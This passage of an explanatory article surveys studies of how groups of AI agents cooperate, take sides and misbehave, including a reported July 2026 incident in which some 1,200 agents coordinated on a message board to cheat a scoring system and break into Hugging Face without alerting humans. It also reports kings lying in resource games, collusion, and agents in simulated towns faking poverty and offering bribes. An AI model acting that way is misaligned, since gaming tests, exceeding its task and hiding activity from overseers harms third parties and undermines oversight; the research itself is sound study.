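| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Across all 11 models, survival was on average 35% lower with a boss than among equals, 73% lower with a king and 87% lower with a king who could lie.

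Despite their apparent greed, these kings scored poorly themselves. If the other three agents have left $84, a king scores 28 by taking it all and 21 by taking nothing. Taking it all gains 7 points but ends the game, while a king who takes nothing can expect at least another 21 in every later round if the others keep taking the same amount. Under a king, the four agents together scored an average of 42 with GPT-4o-mini and 953 with GPT-4o.

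The kings had the relevant knowledge. Borah asked six of the models separately whether taking everything at once or taking a sustainable amount would earn more over several rounds, and they answered correctly at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini agents could also calculate a sustainable amount without error, yet under a king their pool collapsed after a single round. An agent that sought power as a means to a high score would have held back, at least until the last round, as the GPT-4o kings usually did.

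Borah tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with neutral labels in place of "king" and "peasant", which might have prompted the models to act out a story, and found almost no difference. The order of moves and the unlimited right to take seem to have mattered more, at least for those two models.

In six of the models, kings who could lie announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. The false figure was most often too low, which encouraged the others to take less. The rules had offered kings this option, so the result is better evidence that models will lie when allowed to than that they would think of lying themselves.

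These kings had power but engaged in hardly any politics, because they could ignore the other three players. Those three could not talk to one another or remove the king, so the game could not show whether they would have joined forces.

### Which side an agent takes

An agent can favour its own group without expecting anything in return. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) sorted agents into groups with meaningless names such as Blue and Gold and had them spend ten rounds dividing points between a member of their own group and an outsider. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and three from Anthropic.

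When agents gave up nothing by handing out points, many models favoured their own group because of its name alone. Among the 12 that did so clearly, the median gap was about 6 points out of 10, but it fell to about 2 once agents could keep points for themselves. What they had seen during the ten rounds then mattered more. On 11 of the OpenAI models, this history increased favouritism by 3.5 to 8 points, and agents extended that favouritism to strangers with the same group name.

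Chen then gave the agents false histories of their group's behaviour to find out why they favoured their own group. Favouritism nearly disappeared when the group had supposedly treated everyone equally, and the agents favoured outsiders when the group had supposedly done so. They were mostly copying their group's behaviour. Such imitation could start a faction among agents with no conflict of interest, because a habit of favouring a name that forms when it does them no harm could continue after it begins to put them at a disadvantage.

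The agents showed some factional loyalty to their groups. They did not leave on their own to join a richer group, even when moving was free and a purely calculating agent would have gone. Many agents based on weaker models did accept, however, if the richer group invited them.

Three of the most capable models in the study, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, hardly took sides. Astra divided the points equally in 590 of 592 decisions. But it responded strongly to an invented history of hostility between the groups. The strongest models' fairness may therefore depend on the existing relations between groups.

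Model names could also serve as group names. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that groups of agents from different model families cooperated less when the prompt showed each agent's family. In the Hierarchical Game, revealing the same information made no difference. That game had a manager who could punish agents for contributing too little, which may have limited favouritism.

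Assigned roles can override incentives. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026), four agents played an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen in 53 environmental scenarios. In 12 of these, the selfish choices formed a stable outcome in which the industrialist polluted, the government did not regulate, the activist did not campaign and the citizen bought cheap goods. The outcome was stable because no agent could gain by changing its choice alone.

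Agents given a description of their role's motives almost never reached this outcome, even when they could see the full payoff table. With the table but no descriptions, the larger of two Qwen models reached it in 90% of runs and the smaller in 65%, while the Llama and Mistral models never did. All four models were small, and the table had 16 rows, so some agents may have failed to follow it. Still, the Qwen results mean that telling an agent "you are an activist" may determine how the simulation ends.

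Researchers who want partisan agents sometimes have to train them. In *Digital Pantheon*, Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel (2026) simulated the coalition talks that followed Belgium's 2019 Flemish election. They did not expect prompts alone to keep an agent loyal to its party, because ordinary models are trained to be neutral and agreeable. Instead, they trained a separate model for each party on answers based on its manifesto, and taught it to reject both neutral and opposing answers. This is some evidence that language models are not partisan by default, though an agreeable model can still side with whatever faction it is assigned to.

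### Changing the instruction to be selfish

The obvious way to find out how much of an agent's selfishness comes from its prompt is to vary only the instruction to be selfish. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) came close to doing this.

Six copies of a model each start with 40 units and can contribute up to 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions reach 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If not, there is a known risk that everyone loses everything. When that risk is zero, contributing leaves the giver with fewer units and helps nobody.

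The researchers compared a neutrally worded prompt that gave no goal with one that added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". These are the average contributions per agent when the risk was zero:

| Model | No goal stated | Own payoff only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
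| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

One sentence almost eliminated contributions from Claude and Gemini and greatly reduced Qwen's. Without it, most of the models contributed about a fair share even when there was nothing to save.

Even with the sentence, the agents did not always choose the option that paid more. At a 10% risk, an agent keeps 36 units on average if its group contributes nothing, but 20 if it contributes its fair share and the group reaches the target. Claude and Gemini agents still contributed about 20 each, although in separate questions both had mostly identified which choice paid more.

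Huynh and colleagues tried only one wording and did not test the opposite instruction, to care only about the group. The added sentence might have worked partly by making the aim of the game clear. A model may also adopt a selfish goal without being told to. Borah's prompts gave agents a formula for their score but did not tell them to maximise it, yet in the final round a GPT-4o king reasoned, "My goal is to maximize my payoff this month."

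Models also appear to differ in ways that prompts do not remove. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) found that models divided into egoistic and altruistic types, and the division held across several versions of the prompt. Selfish conduct may also outlast the instruction that encouraged it. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) reports that agents from one model, already colluding for reward, kept colluding after researchers removed the instruction to maximise reward.

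Selfish instructions could also spread if people copy whichever agents earn most. Willis and Leibo (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had models write strategies with either a selfish or a collective disposition, then simulated players who imitated the highest earners. In larger groups the selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up worse off. Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six but varied the size of the population they drew them from. Imitation favoured the model that contributed least when the population was only six, but favoured one that contributed its fair share when the population was 30 and the risk was moderate or high. Copying the highest earners therefore doesn't always spread selfishness, but it can when an agent's success depends on beating the few others in its group.

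Nobody seems to have varied the agents' instructions in a game with elections and private offers. Seyedin and colleagues' experiment would be easy to repeat with agents told to maximise the group's earnings, and with agents given no goal. If the offers disappeared in both cases, the instruction to be selfish would best explain them. If agents with no goal still offered deals for a paid job, they would either have wanted tokens already or have inferred from the rules that they were supposed to want them.

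## How 1,200 AI agents treated one another in July 2026

In the games with paid managers and kings, researchers decided what the agents could do to one another and often what they should want. In July 2026, a much larger group of AI agents interacted without any rules written for how they should treat one another. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test of hacking skill, and each was meant to work alone. About 1,200 found a shared message board and worked together on ways to cheat, and about 700 of those helped break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

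OpenAI let three outside researchers study the records, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. Most of the agents were therefore copies of one another, with different tasks and computing budgets.

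### From a request for help to a division of labour

The board began when an agent decided its task was impossible and asked for ideas. It may well have been right, because the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be done in the intended way. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. "We've found other agents!" one reasoned. Some agents with identical tasks formed teams, and dozens or hundreds of others worked on problems common to many tasks.

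About ten hours in, a newcomer with the same task as the founder and a much larger budget asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent them, reasoning that the newcomer could "take over research". It showed no sign of valuing its position for its own sake, whereas the chimpanzee Yeroen at Arnhem gave up the top rank only after months of challenges. But the founder's budget was running down, so it would soon have lost its position anyway.

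The successor sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with the successor. It also appointed recruiters to find volunteers for risky experiments.

The successor had less authority than Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) suggests when it describes a "sprawling hierarchy" under a new boss. Other agents sent nine out of ten assignments, many agents were already working on the same projects, and Wijk and colleagues describe no penalty for turning an assignment down. Other agents also coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face, and the successor seems to have lost interest when the attack did not help with its own plan.

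### Holds, vetoes and quarrels

Agents that shared files and tools could easily undo one another's work. They began to name an owner for each shared item and to post "HOLD" when they wanted others to wait or "VETO" to block a plan.

In one team, agent B was in charge of a file that the team's plan depended on. The file disappeared and B stopped answering. Another agent, D, had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because only B was supposed to change that file. D considered whether breaking this rule was worse than leaving the file missing, and looked at what an agent had done in an earlier emergency. It then announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D for taking over. If D had wanted control for its own sake, it had a good excuse to take over much sooner.

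One agent followed the rules only in form. It proposed a riskier step, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none did. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold. It suspected the culprit was reckless or malicious, and decided to reverse the change and post a veto. A third noticed that many agents were ignoring a hold but decided to respect it anyway.

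These quarrels were about who could change shared work, and do not seem to have been about rank or a larger share of anything. Agents can interfere with each other's work even when they have the same aim.

Impersonation was also a problem because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had mistakenly posted as another and set off something it had not intended. Another worried that an impostor might do this deliberately. At least 19 agents adopted signatures that others could check, mainly for important instructions, and sent 429 signed messages that day. Some agents checked the signatures, but at least one acted on a signed message without checking it. The investigators report no attempt by an outsider to pass as one of the agents.

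### Refusals that stayed inside the group

Agents often recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, and some considered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent called the activity malicious and did not take part. Another continued to take part but avoided actions that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines.

The agents also obeyed at least one ethical veto. One agent asked the board to approve or veto its idea of emailing a researcher to request access to private data. Another agent vetoed the email because it would amount to manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea. The vetoing agent was apparently the one that had found the first way into Hugging Face, so it seems to have objected to one kind of wrongdoing while accepting another.

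Wijk and colleagues searched all the records and found that between three and six agents thought of alerting a human, but none did. One reasoned that reporting the problem was not its task, and others saw no easy way to report it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. One agent that knew the attack was out of bounds concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

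### Sharing results and taking risks

Agents usually posted their discoveries freely, with no clear benefit to their own tasks. The investigators noticed no free-riding, in which an agent would work only on its own problem while urging others to do the research that everyone needed. However, agents preferred shared work that would also help them, and a small fraction kept to their own tasks.

The agents made a few explicit trades. One offered to maintain another's file in return for the same, so that each file would survive if its owner crashed. These trades were a very small part of the traffic, and no report of the incident describes anything like the vote buying in the election experiment.

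The free sharing is less surprising given how little the agents gave up by it. An agent that posted a discovery still had it, whereas an agent in the election experiment lost the tokens it put in the common pool. Each agent also had its own task to pass, so helping another agent did not reduce its own chance of passing.

However, some experiments that agents ran to help others could make an agent fail its own task or crash for good. Others produced a result only after the agent had submitted its work and stopped running, too late for it to use what the group had learned. One agent noted about such an experiment that "board helps others but we don't need", and included it anyway.

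In another case, one agent urged a second, which had little budget left, to try something that might crash it permanently. The second agent announced the test and then went silent, and its record ends just after the test. Over the next ten minutes, the other agents grew concerned and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

Not every agent was willing to take such risks. The agent that had invented one kind of experiment prepared an ambitious version to run on itself, then estimated that the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit and removed the experiment minutes before submitting its work.

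### The agent that promised and hesitated

An agent called KAM1196A agreed to an experiment that, if it went wrong, would almost certainly make the agent fail its task. It reasoned, "We should obey collective," but when the time came, it tried to postpone the experiment by two hours.

Another agent pressed KAM1196A to go ahead with the experiment, arguing that it had no score left to lose, that the result could "save hundreds", and that it should honour its commitment. KAM1196A was reluctant to give up its remaining budget, but weighed this against fairness and the value of the information to others, and ended with "We'll honor". The investigators could not confirm that it carried out the experiment.

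This exchange is closer to politics than most of what happened on the board, because the two agents wanted different things and the second was trying to change KAM1196A's decision. It made arguments and reminded KAM1196A of a promise, but it offered nothing in return and made no threat.

The claim that KAM1196A had nothing to lose was common. Many agents thought the scorer would detect and reject the way they had obtained their answers, and they called themselves "poisoned". Recruiters also looked for agents whose budgets had nearly run out. Even the agent that others persuaded to sacrifice its run while it had a very large budget left thought its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

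Suppose running an experiment eliminates an agent's own chance of passing but raises the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each, adding three passes on average. An agent that wants as many agents as possible to pass should run the experiment whether its own chance is 1% or 90%. An agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to run it, but at 1% it gives up so little that a slight habit of obeying requests could be enough to make it agree. The sacrifices of agents that thought they had already failed are therefore weak evidence that they cared about the others. Better evidence would come from agents that expected to pass and took a serious risk anyway. A few of the agents that added experiments to their final submissions may fit this description, but it is unclear how much they thought they were risking.

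The poisoned agents were also mistaken, because OpenAI had not set up the check they feared. They could have passed by submitting the answers they already had, so some of them gave up much more than they realised.

### Why they joined the attack

The investigators had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its peak hour on 11 July and tag every reason they gave, though nobody checked the tags in detail. The model tagged 97 agents as seeking information about the scoring or access to the scorer, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 as following an assignment or dividing up the work, and 21 as trying to help peers or strengthen the group. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scoring for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%, so helping others could have been the main motive for at most about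 a tenth.

These numbers make it hard to describe the attack as mainly an act of loyalty. They do not show that the agents were selfish either. Information about the scoring would have helped all of them, so an agent could have joined to get it whether its goal was shared or self-regarding. The tags also cover only the decision to join the attack, so they are little help in explaining why agents volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs.

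Training may explain part of the behaviour. One researcher noted that developers had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If so, they may have treated a request on the board much as they would an instruction from a colleague. KAM1196A's remark about obeying the collective fits this explanation at least as well as it fits altruism. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

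### How far the agents resembled an insect colony

In some respects the board resembled an insect colony. Most of its members were copies, and newcomers joined the work almost at once, as an Argentine ant joins strangers from its own supercolony. The agents that took the greatest risks often had the least to gain from holding back, like honeybee workers, whose eggs would almost never survive.

Unlike the ants, though, the agents could argue about what to do, and one could promise to make a sacrifice and then have second thoughts. Kinship helps explain the insects' generosity, but the agents' likeness does not explain theirs in the same way, because Hamilton's rule concerns reproduction and the agents did not reproduce. They did share an aim. Many had tasks they believed were impossible, and a general way of fooling the scorer would have helped them all.

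Wijk and colleagues describe vetoes and persuasion, but no punishment of agents that kept to their own tasks. The board therefore seems more like a young carpenter ant colony, with little to police, than a honeybee colony that depends on policing.

Nobody knows what the same agents would have done if their interests had been opposed. If OpenAI had told them that only the ten best would pass, sharing a discovery would have helped a rival, and copies with selfish goals would have had reason to hide their results or form small alliances. If they had still shared with everyone, that would have been much stronger evidence of a common goal or a fixed habit of helping.

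The teams on the board formed around tasks and projects, and were not clearly factions. The investigators describe no lasting group whose members backed one another against the rest, but they had little time to study the agents' team structures and could have missed one. The board as a whole was more like a faction in relation to OpenAI, because the agents helped one another get round the company's rules and told nobody. But most of the agents stopped running within four days, and they were mainly trying to fool an automatic scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents were trying to deceive people.

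### What the investigators could not establish

The records are unusually detailed, but they cover only agents that used the board. Tens of thousands of others were running, and many of those on the board had come looking for a way to cheat on a task they could not do, so we cannot infer from the records how a typical agent would behave. The 1,200 agents are also not independent observations, because most ran on the same model and they read one another's messages.

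The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, and checked what they could by hand. They warn that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and may have described the agents' reasoning too charitably or made their coordination look more impressive than it was.

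The investigators estimate that the records include a little over 90% of the activity on the board. About 7% of the records contain entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small tests. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They could not run new tests on the main model, and they did not study events after 13 July.

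### Towns with theft, arson and a constitution

AI agents behaved quite differently in a simulation that made each one responsible for its own survival. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten agents in each of five copies of a town for 15 days. The agents had jobs, memories and more than 120 tools, and they died if they ran out of energy or the others voted to remove them. They could pass laws with 70% of the vote. The rules forbade theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents had tools for stealing, punching and burning buildings.

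| Model running the agents | Alive at the end | Crime | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | Moderate, with some dissent |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rose fast until all had died, within four days | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very little | None |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Rose fast, then levelled off | The most votes, closely divided |

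The towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions, so the choice of model probably explains much of the difference. Akkil and colleagues report one run for each town but say that repeated runs were broadly alike. They used cheaper models instead of each company's best, so the table does not show how the strongest models would behave.

The peaceful Claude town also had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent some, although the town's accounts showed that it still had credits. These agents took advantage of each other's generosity even though they were copies of one model. The investigators did not see this kind of free-riding in July. Agents in the towns had more reason to free-ride, because any credits they received came out of another agent's balance. But the models were also different, so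 we cannot attribute the contrast to incentives alone.

The agents proposed corrupt deals much more often than they carried them out. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes, which in this study meant paying one agent to harm or pressure another. Across all five towns, the researchers could confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes. One trade was a vote for a vote, and in the other the seller publicly rejected the payment and returned it. Agents in the election experiment were also readier to propose bargains than to carry them out.

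In the mixed town, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes while a third committed three, so copies of one model can behave very differently in the same place. Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions in the mixed town, compared with 4.6% in their own town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. This is plausible, but the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and the higher figure comes from a town that was collapsing.

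### Agreement without a reward

Agents can also come to act alike when they have nothing to gain from it. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, split a group of agents evenly between two meaningless labels. One agent at a time saw which label each of the others supported and chose which to support next. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

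Most models tended to choose the more popular label. De Marzo and colleagues describe the chance that an agent picks the first label as

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the first label's lead as a share of the group, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, called the majority force, measures how strongly the agents follow the majority. If 60 of 100 agents support the first label, m is 0.2. With β at 0, the next agent chooses at random. With β at 1, it picks the first label about 60% of the time, so the majority does not grow. With β at 3, that rises to 77%, and a small lead soon becomes a large one.

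Larger groups need a stronger majority force, β, to reach complete agreement. The threshold is roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also fell as the group grew. Llama 3 70B agents could reliably agree only in groups of up to about 30, and GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80. GPT-4 Turbo agents reached complete agreement in a group of 1,000, though the researchers ran that test only once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at that size.

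The more capable models could generally keep larger groups in agreement. This is some evidence that capability helps agents act together, at least among these models from 2023 and 2024, but none of the agents had any reason to disagree. When a group failed to agree, the program divided it by label and started again with the parts. The members of each part had no conflict of interest with the others and did nothing for one another, so the parts were not factions.

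The standard prompt called the other agents "your friends", which might have encouraged conformity, but the most capable models behaved almost the same with other wordings. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo says the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can already cooperate on complex tasks.

Conformity could help explain the events of July. On 11 July the share of agents on the board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%, and at least one agent gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue. But the agents were also reading news that the attack was working, which gave them a reason to join regardless of what the majority did. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give new agents the same news on a simulated board where most other agents had refused to take part.
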